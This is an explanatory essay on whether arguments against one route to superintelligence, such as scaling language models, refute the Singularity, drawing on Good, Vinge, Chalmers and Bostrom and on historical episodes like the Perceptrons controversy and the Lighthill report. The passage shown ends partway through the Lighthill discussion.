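# Whether an argument against one route to superintelligence refutes the Singularity

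## What is the Singularity, and by what routes might it come?

The technological Singularity is the hypothetical creation of greater-than-human intelligence, followed by change too fast and too deep for anyone today to forecast. Most discussion of it concerns artificial intelligence (AI), but writers have also proposed copying brains into software, linking people closely to computers, and improving the human brain by biological means. Each is a proposed route to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, whatever it is made of. Critics tend to argue against one route at a time. Their most common target at present is scaling, in which developers improve a language model (a neural network that learns to predict text) by giving it more computing power, data and parameters while keeping the basic method. Some critics expect scaling to fail and conclude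 that no Singularity will happen. Whether that follows depends on what the Singularity is and how many routes could lead to it.

### The argument and the word

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument for the Singularity in 1965, before it had that name. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* describes a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and to leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

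In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains the step on which the argument depends. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. People designed the first machine, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth of this kind, in which each generation of systems designs a more capable one.

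The name came from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who used it in a 1983 opinion article and gave the idea its best-known statement ten years later at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater-than-human intelligence". He argued that progress driven by such entities would be much faster, and would probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He compared this speedup to the evolution of human intelligence. Animals adapt to many problems only as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can solve the same problems thousands of times faster by simulating possibilities in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would open a comparable gap between themselves and humans.

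The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, as his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. Vinge thought that von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He is not entirely consistent, since elsewhere in the same essay he calls the intellectual runaway the essence.

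Chalmers distinguishes three later uses of the word "singularity". In a loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it means a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers himself uses it only for Good's recursive intelligence explosion, whether or not speed and intelligence become infinite. This is narrower than Vinge's definition, which starts from the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and treats the explosion mostly as what follows.

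In 2026 some leaders of AI companies said that the Singularity had begun. "We're now, like, in the singularity," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). ABC News explained the word as technology that can improve itself, but The Indian Express's *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reported that he described an exponential curve with no single tipping point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the Singularity had begun, in a speech of 17 October that he printed in *Import AI 477* (2026). He meant that AI was speeding up science and technology until people struggle to keep pace. Both men were using something close to the loose sense, so they could be right about the acceleration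 even if superintelligence had not arrived.

### From human level to superintelligence

"Greater than human" covers a wide range, and Chalmers distinguishes three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. This is roughly what other writers call human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers uses AI++ to mean superintelligence, though he is thinking mainly of machines.

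His argument then has three steps: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from exercising their capacity to create others, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

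Getting from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because nobody knows how to use it to produce a series of ever more intelligent children. Whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's structure and activity into a computer closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, has a similar limit, because past a certain point improving the copy only makes it more faithful to the original. Chalmers thinks emulations might still speed up progress, because researchers could run them on faster hardware, modify them, or learn from them how thinking works, but researchers would need some other method to get the rest of the way to AI+.

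Chalmers's crucial assumption in the step from AI+ to AI++ is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point, and Chalmers gives a hundredfold increase as an example of what superintelligence might require. But he also considers an opponent who suggests diminishing returns, so that a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21 per cent above the starting point, so there would be no explosion even though every machine designed a more intelligent one.

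(All of this takes for granted that intelligence is a quantity one can measure and compare across systems. Chalmers grants that many researchers doubt it, and he shows that the argument can do without it. Some narrower capacity will serve, programming ability for instance, provided that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it again, and provided that it goes along with abilities that people care about.)

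### The lists of routes

Vinge named four means by which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

1. Engineers may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks may "wake up", together with their users, as superhumanly intelligent entities.
3. Interfaces between people and computers may become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
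4. Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge remarked in passing that having several possible routes was another reason to expect the Singularity. All but the biological route, he noted, depend on better computer hardware. He called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification, a term that now usually includes biological enhancement as well. He thought amplification was probably easier to achieve than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. As an everyday example, he wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

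The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the other commonly cited list in the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). He names five routes: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, the improvement of biological cognition, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. His list nearly matches Vinge's, but he lists emulation separately, where Vinge has a single entry for superhuman computers, and he includes organisations that become more intelligent as wholes.

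A route on either list can help another reach superintelligence even if it stops well short itself. In an article for The Conversation, Bostrom argues that enhancing human biology would hasten the arrival of superintelligent machines, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He also argues that no enhanced biological cortex could match the ultimate limits of machine hardware. Chalmers likewise suspects that enhanced brains would be at best an early stage of an intelligence explosion. Bostrom also expects work towards emulation to contribute to AI that borrows some of the brain's principles before anyone manages a faithful copy.

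### Three grains of "route"

People who count routes to the Singularity do not always count the same sort of thing, because "route" has at least three senses, which we can call kind, method and loop. The senses differ in how finely they divide the routes or in what they divide them by.

Routes differ in kind according to what becomes superintelligent: a machine, an enhanced person, or a network of people and computers. Vinge's list mostly separates routes in this way. The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, also distinguishes two scenarios by kind. In one, superintelligent machines emerge, and the stories people tell about this are often dark. In the other, humans merge with their technology and become superintelligent themselves, usually in a brighter story in which disease and ageing disappear. Eden complains that the press mixes the two up and that this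 has caused endless confusion, though he cites only one newspaper article and one magazine article as instances. He also finds that critics often attack the plots of films, as if scholars had hypothesised a robot uprising like the one in *The Terminator*. Either mistake leads people to refute something the other side did not claim. But the border between the scenarios depends partly on how terms are defined. Chalmers, for example, classes people with brain implants as artificial systems, so a sufficiently intelligent one would count as AI+.

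Routes can be classified by method, meaning how engineers would build the system. Within AI, Chalmers lists direct programming, in which people write the program from scratch; machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities by exposure to a suitable environment; artificial evolution, in which programs vary and the better ones survive; and brain emulation. He doubts only direct programming. In The Conversation, Bostrom instead lists designs that borrow principles from the brain, designs that mathematicians work out from first principles, brute computational search, and emulation. Scaling language models is also a method, but a narrow one, as it is only one programme within machine learning. The number of routes depends on the classification, since emulation is a separate route in Bostrom's book but one method of producing AI in Chalmers's paper.

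Routes to the Singularity differ in the feedback loop that drives growth. In Good's version, designers become more intelligent and so design more intelligent successors. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a loop based on speed. Suppose that processors double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and that human-level AIs running on those processors take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the AIs now run twice as fast, and the next takes six months, so the whole infinite series would fit into four years, although physical limits would stop it before then. This loop doesn't require any AI to be more intelligent than a human. Solomonoff also considered a loop based on numbers, in which the population of artificial AI researchers grows rapidly. The loops are logically independent, as Chalmers observes of intelligence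 and speed, but they would reinforce one another.

How general an objection is depends on how finely the routes are divided. The claim that a system trained on text can never learn to reason reliably applies to one method of building AI and has no bearing on emulation or enhanced people. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that no computation can reproduce human thought. If he is right, the objection applies to every method that uses an ordinary computer, but it is still specific to that kind of machine, because an enhanced human would keep whatever the brain has. (Other machines might not be ruled out. Penrose allows that the brain is a mechanical system that exploits certain quantum processes, and Chalmers replies that an artificial system might exploit them too.) An end to faster chips would break the speed loop and hamper most methods of building AI, but a purely biological route could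 continue. The suggestion that more intelligent systems may be no better at design applies to both machines and enhanced humans, but it is an objection to an intelligence loop and leaves open whether people could build a superintelligence by their own slow efforts.

### Four claims

That last objection is directed at the manner of superintelligence's arrival rather than at its possibility. Writers on both sides often run together four claims that need different evidence:

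1. Superintelligence is possible. Some system that obeys the laws of physics could have it.
2. It will come eventually. Someone will in fact create it, at some date.
3. It will come soon. The date is near, usually within decades.
4. It will come explosively. Growth from around the human level to far beyond it will be rapid, because each generation of systems speeds the making of the next.

Chalmers argues that superintelligence is possible on the grounds that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, and that human brains are unlikely to be close to the physical limits of information processing. These points don't establish when it would arrive. Concluding that it will eventually arrive also requires assuming that people will acquire the capacity to build it and that nothing will stop them from using that capacity. Bostrom states such assumptions explicitly in The Conversation.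 He thinks superintelligence is very likely, assuming that scientific and technological progress continues and no catastrophe comes first, but he says he has no strong opinion about when.

Of the claims made about the Singularity, the claim that it will come soon has the poorest record. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but none was built. In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, in an essay he later marked as obsolete. Vinge predicted it would come between 2005 and 2030, a period that has not quite ended. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. A missed date is direct evidence against the forecast that contained it, but it is evidence against the Singularity ever coming only to the extent that it shows the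 forecaster misjudged the difficulty.

Whether superintelligence arrives explosively is a separate question from when it arrives. An explosion could begin three centuries from now, and superintelligence could arrive within decades through a long series of modest improvements. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson holds roughly this kind of position. Chaisson accepts accelerating change and the emergence of superintelligence, but rejects the Singularity because he denies that the step would be more important, on a cosmic scale, than earlier increases in complexity.

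The Singularity, as Vinge defined it, is the nearly explosive change that would follow the eventual creation of greater-than-human minds. His definition sets no deadline, although he had his own expectations about timing. Nor does it strictly require a runaway loop, because Vinge held that progress would already be much faster once such minds were doing the research, before they had designed any successors. A critic who says that there will be no Singularity may therefore be denying that such minds can exist, that anyone will create them, or that they would change the world as fast as Vinge supposed. If the critic means only that it will not happen by 2030 or 2045, Vinge's dates may be wrong, but the objection doesn't affect his definition.

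## Why does a case against one route leave the others standing?

Suppose a critic shows that one route, call it R, will never produce superintelligence. To conclude that nothing else will produce it either, the critic needs a further premise, and critics often leave it out. Without it, the argument runs:

1. If route R works, there will be superintelligence.
2. Route R will not work.
3. Therefore there will be no superintelligence.

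Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because the first premise covers only the case in which R works. Logicians call this error denying the antecedent, the antecedent being the "if" part of a conditional sentence. A commuter might know that she will get to the office if the 8.15 train runs, and then learn that it has been cancelled. She would make the same mistake if she concluded that she won't get to the office, since she could take the bus.

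Any one of three extra premises would repair the argument:

1. R is the only route. The commuter's office might stand on an island that only the railway reaches.
2. Every route passes through R. There might be a bus, but one that leaves from a town she can reach only on the 8.15.
3. R fails for a reason that every route shares. Snow might have stopped the train and closed the roads as well.

Let R mean "route R works" and S mean "there will be superintelligence". In the faulty argument, the critic infers ¬S from R → S and ¬R, which is invalid. If R is the only route, or if every route passes through it, then S → R, and ¬S does follow from ¬R. If the routes share a weakness, they all need some condition C, so S → C, and the critic can infer ¬S from ¬C. None of these repaired arguments uses R → S.

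Each repair is a claim about routes other than R, so a critic can document R's failure in great detail without supporting the premise the conclusion depends on. The detail helps only when it reveals a reason for failure that also applies to other routes. Critics who leave a premise unstated may still have one in mind, and it may be true. Someone who expects scaling to fail might believe that nobody has a serious alternative, or that work on the alternatives will stall without help from much better language models. Those claims are reasonable to debate, but they need separate evidence.

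### Flight and perpetual motion

For centuries, people tried and failed to fly in machines with flapping wings. A flapping wing has to hold the craft up and drive it forward at the same time, and human muscles are too weak to power one large enough to lift a person easily. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched a craft that separated the two jobs, with a fixed wing for lift and paddles for thrust. The Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane with fixed wings in 1903. A sceptic in 1890 would have had a good case that flapping machines would not carry passengers, but would have been wrong to conclude that no machine would.

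Inventors have also proposed many designs for perpetual motion machines, such as wheels with shifting weights, water wheels that pump their own water, and arrangements of magnets. The simplest kind would do work forever without any supply of energy, which the conservation of energy forbids. A physicist can therefore reject a new design of this kind without examining its mechanism, and an inventor can't answer the objection by pointing to other such designs, because it applies to them too.

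In 1890 flight and perpetual motion both had long records of failure, so no one could have told from the record alone which was hopeless. Writing in 2010, Chalmers conceded that AI had a similar record. Every path had proved surprisingly difficult, and pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions that failed. He thought this should make people reassess their beliefs, though he still expected AI to be possible eventually. To tell flight from perpetual motion, one has to know why the attempts failed, and it also helps to know whether the thing attempted already occurs in nature.

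In a 1976 passage that Bostrom quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that birds, bats and insects showed heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it, and that intelligent animals show the same about intelligence. This comparison supports human-level AI better than it supports superintelligence. Humans show that matter can be arranged to think as well as a human, but nobody has seen anything that thinks far better. A ceiling a little above the human level would block every route to superintelligence. Chalmers thinks such a ceiling unlikely, because the space of possible computations is vast and it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to its limits. That seems right as a matter of probability, but it rests on what would be surprising rather than on an existing example, like birds in the case of flight.

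### The argument from many routes

An argument against one route leaves the others open, and several writers also treat the existence of several routes as evidence that superintelligence will come. Vinge remarked in passing that several possible means were "another reason for having confidence". The Singularity Institute, an organisation set up to promote and study the idea, put more weight on this point in *What is the Singularity?* (2010), which survives in a blog's copy of that year. It lists AI, brain–computer interfaces, biological augmentation of the brain, genetic engineering, and brain scans followed by emulation, and calls them "several independent technologies all heading in the direction of the Singularity". The Institute thought that some would probably arrive much earlier than others, but that one was enough, and that it might be "something unforeseen". Bostrom made the point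 more cautiously in 2014, writing that the existence of multiple paths "increases the probability that the destination can be reached".

These claims differ in strength. Bostrom's is the safest. If a second route has any chance of working in circumstances where the first fails, adding it raises the probability that at least one will work. The increase may be tiny, and Bostrom does not treat his five routes as equally promising. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a guide to the book in diagrams, he thinks brain–computer interfaces are unlikely to lead to superintelligence. The Institute claims more by calling the routes "independent", since routes that need the same inputs could fail together. Vinge's "confidence" depends on how good the routes are, because adding hopeless routes would not justify it.

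Vinge himself explained how the failure of one route could block the others. He discussed the possibility that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. If so, he wrote, or if Penrose or the philosopher John Searle was right about machines, "we might never see a Singularity". The failure of AI alone would not rule out the other routes he had listed, but Vinge gave a reason why they might fail with it. Chips become harder to design as they become more complex, so hardware would stop improving if nobody could automate the design work, and three of his four routes depended on better hardware. In a reprint of the essay, Vinge adds that the biological route also depends on hardware, indirectly.

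This is a version of the second repair, in which every route passes through R, and events can test it. Vinge expected hardware performance to begin leveling off in the early 2000s if machine intelligence was impossible. Chip makers kept improving their products long after that, so the leveling off did not begin in the period he named.

### Two arguments that some route works

Counting routes gives no reason to think that any of them works. Chalmers offers two such reasons for human-level AI, which is the first stage of his argument for superintelligence. The first is the emulation argument:

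1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ appears to be one, and he sees no reason to treat the brain as an exception. He supports the second premise by claiming that we can simulate physical processes at the smallest scale as closely as we like, and so can simulate any machine made of them. The third premise is nearly true by definition, since an emulation reproduces the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour and Chalmers counts anything that does so as AI. He uses the argument to show that at least one way to human-level AI exists, and does not predict that emulation will come first. A critic who rules out AI altogether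 therefore has to reject one of the premises.

In 2012 Chalmers answered 26 articles about his paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, some of which cast doubt on the second premise. Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate before long. Chalmers replied with a rough timetable. He thought researchers should be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and how these change by the end of this century. He allowed a second century for whatever structure remained and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that such estimates "are not science", but they show how much the argument depends on his generous definition of "before long". It is therefore of little use to a reader who cares about the next few decades.

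Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, argued that designing a system more intelligent than a human would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers could answer by pointing to other routes. Engineers could copy a brain by brute force without understanding it, then learn from experiments on the copy. Machine learning and artificial evolution might not resemble human thinking at all. Aleksander's argument is a good objection to the plan of writing down a theory of the mind and programming it, but it doesn't apply to these other routes.

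Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. A critic might reply that evolution had supernatural help, needed a history too complex for anyone to repeat, or was enormously lucky. Chalmers therefore suggests a more careful premise, that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which makes the disagreement explicit.

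The possibility that evolution needed luck to produce intelligence is harder to dismiss than the possibility that it needed a miracle. As Chalmers reports, Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman pointed out that intelligence might evolve on only a handful of planets in the universe. Anyone who asks how it evolved must live on one of those planets. Because of this selection effect, we would find that intelligence evolved here whether that was easy or almost impossible. Shulman and Bostrom also discussed two reasons for thinking that it was easy, and Chalmers is sympathetic to both. First, if intelligence evolves easily, the universe contains many more intelligent beings, and according to a disputed principle of reasoning, the mere fact that we are intelligent beings favours that hypothesis. Second, some intelligence evolved separately in octopuses, and the selection effect doesn't undermine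 that evidence.

Bostrom has other doubts about the evolutionary argument. Engineers have matched evolution at flight and sonar, but they lag far behind it at self-repair and immune defence. In his view, evolution sets at best an upper limit on how hard intelligence is to design, and that limit may lie far above present abilities. He also estimated the computing power needed to repeat evolution on a computer in one year. Assuming about 10²⁵ neurons in all the world's animals and a billion years of evolution, he arrived at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 managed about 3 × 10¹⁶, and he thought that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. A search aimed at intelligence would waste less effort than natural selection, but Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computing power needed by five orders of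 magnitude or twenty-five, so the argument gives almost no guidance about timing.

Chalmers responded to the problems of complexity and luck in 2012 by relying mainly on emulation and giving the evolutionary argument a secondary role. This was sensible, because copying a brain doesn't require knowing how improbable its evolution was.

### Critics of algorithms and symbols

Chalmers sorts the best-known critics of AI by the premise of the emulation argument that each would reject. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. He relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. Lucas thought a person could see that this sentence is true, and so could do something that a machine following the rules could not. Penrose later based his own case against computation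 on a similar argument. A common reply is that a person can see that the sentence is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about rules complicated enough to match a human mind.

Chalmers replies that a Singularity does not require the machine to be an ordinary computer, or to compute at all, so the machine could use whatever quantum processes Penrose thinks the brain uses. He also thinks the Gödel arguments fail, but this reply does not depend on that.

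Chalmers's reply succeeds logically against Penrose, who left open the possibility that a different kind of machine could match the mind, but it does less to defend the timetable. If Penrose is right about computation, engineers would have to start again with a physical process that nobody has shown to matter for thought, and it would be hard to justify expecting them to finish within centuries. The reply is weaker still against Lucas. If he meant that the mind surpasses machines of every kind, including those that use exotic physics, he rejects the first premise, and appealing to another kind of machine does not answer him.

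The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord revived this line of attack in his 2012 commentary. He argued that a system at the level of an ordinary computer can never create one that surpasses all such computers, so no chain of successors that starts from ordinary AI will reach superintelligence. He added that humans already stand at the higher level and AI is confined to the lower. Chalmers's answers amount to a dilemma:

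- If humans are at the level of ordinary computers, so are mice, apes and Einstein. That level has room for enormous differences in intelligence, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of it.
- If humans are above that level, then nature contains processes that ordinary computers cannot reproduce, and there is no obvious reason why people could not build with them.

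Chalmers adds that an ordinary AI might also build machines that use non-computational physical processes. The theorems about computers limit what a program can produce from its own resources and digital inputs, but they do not stop it from observing such a process and directing the assembly of a machine that uses it. This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is impossible, though again it doesn't estimate when anyone would find such a process.

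In his 1972 book, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by manipulating symbols according to rules, which was how most AI programs of the time worked. Chalmers replies that Dreyfus allows the brain to be another sort of mechanism, perhaps one that relies on connectionist processes. Engineers can build connectionist systems, in which many simple units influence one another through connections of varying strength.

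The reply is stronger here than it was against Penrose because it needs no unknown physics. An ordinary computer can simulate a connectionist network. The computer follows rules of arithmetic to update the units, but nobody has to write down the rules of thinking that Dreyfus said did not exist. Today's language models are networks of this kind, so showing that intelligence does not consist of explicit rules is not enough to dismiss them.

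Other commentators raised related objections in 2012. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield feared that AI would leave out understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen that it would leave out the body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn that it would leave out culture. Chalmers answers that his argument still holds if "understanding" replaces "intelligence" throughout. If a body and a culture are essential, builders can give the AI a robot body and companions, or simulate an environment along with the brain. This would take more resources, but the objections don't show that emulation cannot work.

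### Critics who deny the mind

Searle and the philosopher Ned Block attack the third premise. They grant that emulating a brain might reproduce all its behaviour, but deny that the result would have to be a mind. Searle's example is a man who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions for handling characters he cannot read. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stage of a conversation and looks up the next one. Both give good answers without understanding them.

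Chalmers concedes the point for the sake of this argument. He stipulates that "intelligence" refers only to a system's behaviour, meaning its physical outputs, and its dispositions to behave. The stipulation suits the subject, though it may look like winning by definition, especially as Block designed his example to discredit such definitions. A chip design can be better even if its designer didn't understand it, and another machine can still use it to design the next one. Chalmers writes that if a system's outputs appear superintelligent, they will transform the world whether or not the system is conscious. Bostrom also leaves conscious experience out of his definition of superintelligence.

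Searle and Block could both be right without making the Singularity any less likely. Their arguments matter for other questions, such as whether people would survive having their brains copied into computers. They also count against Vinge's first route as he worded it, since he specified computers that were "awake". Vinge conceded more than he needed to when he said there might be no Singularity if Searle was right. The obstacle he described was that nobody would be able to automate hardware design, but an unconscious machine could do that.

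### The dualist

A critic might instead say that the brain is not a machine at all. A Cartesian dualist holds that the mind, or some part of it, is not physical but still acts on the brain and changes what people do. If so, a perfect copy of the physical brain might lack whatever does the thinking. The same doubt applies to anything else built from physical parts alone, so proposing a different kind of machine does not answer the dualist.

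Chalmers takes this objection more seriously than many defenders of AI do, partly because he is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness. He thinks the evidence favours a mechanical brain, and that if consciousness influences behaviour, people could probably emulate its influence. But he considers the matter unsettled and says the objection should "at least be registered". Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* calls the claim that no artificial system can match the mind at best unproven, because the brain operates by the laws of physics, perhaps including some that nobody yet understands. This assumes what the dualist denies. Chalmers's answer is better because he treats the premise as a fallible judgement about the evidence.

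Even if dualism is true, it does not rule out superintelligence. A biologically enhanced brain would presumably keep whatever link to a non-physical mind an ordinary brain has, so enhanced people could still become far more intelligent than anyone alive. Ruling this out takes a separate argument, and a critic could build one on Chalmers's claims that biological processing is probably limited in speed and that the brain's architecture may also limit thought. If the critic established both points and showed that these limits would keep even groups of enhanced people working together below superintelligence, they would have a valid case that there will be no superintelligence. That case would need at least two arguments, because neither covers all the routes by itself.

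## Which past arguments against one approach were taken to cover the whole field?

Critics, or their readers, have sometimes stretched a good argument against one method to cover all of AI. One such argument appeared in 1969, around the time most American researchers turned away from neural networks. After another appeared in 1973, a British research council cut its support for AI. A third, from 2011, concerns the difficulty of understanding the brain, and a fourth, from 2024, is a mathematical proof about machine learning.

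### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s as a machine that could learn to recognise patterns. In its simplest form it is a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Rosenblatt's learning rule adjusts the weights after each wrong answer. If some setting of the weights gives the right answer for every example, the rule will find one in a finite number of steps. The rival approach was symbolic AI, the rule-following kind that Dreyfus attacked.

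Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked for which tasks such a setting exists. Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved that for some simple tasks there is none. The best-known example is exclusive-or, which requires the neuron to fire when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The four possible pairs of inputs impose four conditions:

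1. For inputs 0 and 0 the neuron must stay silent, so 0 ≤ t.
2. For inputs 1 and 0 it must fire, so w₁ > t.
3. For inputs 0 and 1 it must fire, so w₂ > t.
4. For inputs 1 and 1 it must stay silent, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The first condition makes t zero or positive, so 2t is at least t, and w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no such weights exist and training cannot find them.

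Two extra neurons between the inputs and the output solve the problem. The first fires when at least one input is 1 (x₁ + x₂ > 0.5), and the second fires only when both are 1 (x₁ + x₂ > 1.5). The output neuron subtracts the second signal from the first and fires when the result exceeds 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | At least one | Both | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
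| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Engineers call the extra neurons a hidden layer, because they are neither inputs nor outputs.

The theorems in the book go further than this textbook example. Rosenblatt's machines had a layer of fixed detectors in front of the trainable neuron, and a detector that covered both inputs would make exclusive-or easy. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of a picture a detector has to cover. They proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of active points is odd only if at least one detector covers every point. Exclusive-or is the two-point case of this task. They also proved that a perceptron can tell whether a figure is all in one piece only if the number of points covered by some detector grows without limit as the picture grows. A perceptron whose detectors each cover only a small area can't do either task on large pictures.

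Minsky and Papert's proof applies only to machines with one trainable layer. They knew that networks with more layers could compute exclusive-or, but such networks were hard to train because Rosenblatt's rule gave no way to work out which hidden neuron had caused a wrong answer. Their book devoted little space to these networks. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's attractive features to carry over, and reported their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". But they called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem, and they allowed that somebody might yet discover a powerful learning theorem for several layers.

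Many readers took the argument against perceptrons to cover neural networks in general. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) describes an official account in which further progress with neural networks was impossible and AI researchers had to abandon them. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert retold this account as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. He cast Minsky and himself as the huntsman whom the jealous sister sends to kill Snow White.

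Historians disagree about how much *Perceptrons* contributed to the fall in funding. The simplest account is that funding stopped because the book was published. Olazaran argues that the official reading of the proofs grew out of the rise of symbolic AI, which had acquired its own institutions and funding channels and needed to justify them. Specialists had interpreted the same results in several ways. Important groups had also changed direction before the book came out, which supports his argument. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) discusses the end of the dispute separately for Rosenblatt, a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), and the group around the engineer Bernard Widrow. Widrow's group had failed to train networks with several adaptive layers and had moved into signal processing. The SRI group had turned to a robot that planned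 its actions by symbolic reasoning.

Funding had also been uneven for years. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* points to Marvin Denicoff, an official at the US Office of Naval Research, whom Olazaran quotes on this. Denicoff's office supported Rosenblatt on a much smaller scale than ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported symbolic AI. Hardware was also an obstacle. A commenter on the forum page *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that special circuits for neural networks would have needed unaffordable amounts of silicon, though this is an engineer's estimate, not a historical finding.

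Papert admitted that there had been some hostility behind their research, and that he and Minsky had thought money and effort were being wasted on perceptrons. Their book most likely gave people who had other reasons for leaving the field a respectable scientific one, and hastened a decline that had already begun, though nobody can say by how much.

The guess about several layers was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which others had worked out earlier in various forms. It replaces the neuron's abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so the program can use calculus to work out how a small change to any weight, in any layer, would affect the error. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. One of their first demonstrations was a network that learned exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert replied in a new edition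 in 1988 that success on such small problems did not show the method would work on large ones. This was a fair warning at the time, but engineers have since trained networks with many layers and billions of weights, including today's language models. The 1969 proofs are still correct, but they have never applied to multilayer networks like these.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain the argument was about search. The Science Research Council, which paid for most university science, wanted help deciding which AI projects to support, partly because of quarrels inside the AI department at Edinburgh. It turned to the mathematician Sir James Lighthill. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, introduces him in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* as a famous hydrodynamicist with no previous acquaintance with the field. Lighthill acknowledged this in *Artificial Intelligence* and offered the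 Council a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, or machines for practical jobs in industry, science and defence. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was work on robots and general problem-solving, which he saw as a bridge between the other two. He found some disappointment in all three, but thought A and C had sound purposes of their own and judged B a failure. According to the wiki article *Lighthill report*, he thought that attempts to build a robot with hand–eye coordination and common sense had been entirely disappointing, and that chess programs played no better than human amateurs.

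His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program plans by trying every possible sequence of steps. If it has b options at each step and looks d steps ahead, it must examine bᵈ sequences. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining 35¹⁰ sequences, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵. A computer that examined a million sequences per second would need 87 years. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two moves further in the same time.

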